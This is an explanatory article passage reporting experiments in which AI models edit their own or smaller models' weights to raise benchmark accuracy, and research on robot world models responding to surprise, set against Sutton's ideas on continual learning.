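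In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits to itself and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4 points, and the third produced a gain small enough to be due to chance. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. In a related experiment by MIT researchers, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%.

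These results show that a model can improve weights, including its own, without the usual training. They still fall short of what Sutton wants. Each session in the Illinois experiment restarted from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and the model learned from problems that someone had already graded. The Rio Times also mentions an earlier system, SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it.

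Work on robots comes closer to Sutton's idea of surprise. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a method by Ying Wang and colleagues for a robot's *world model*, the part that predicts what will happen. When an object is lighter than expected, for example, the world model can respond to the mismatch while the robot is still planning, instead of relying entirely on its training.
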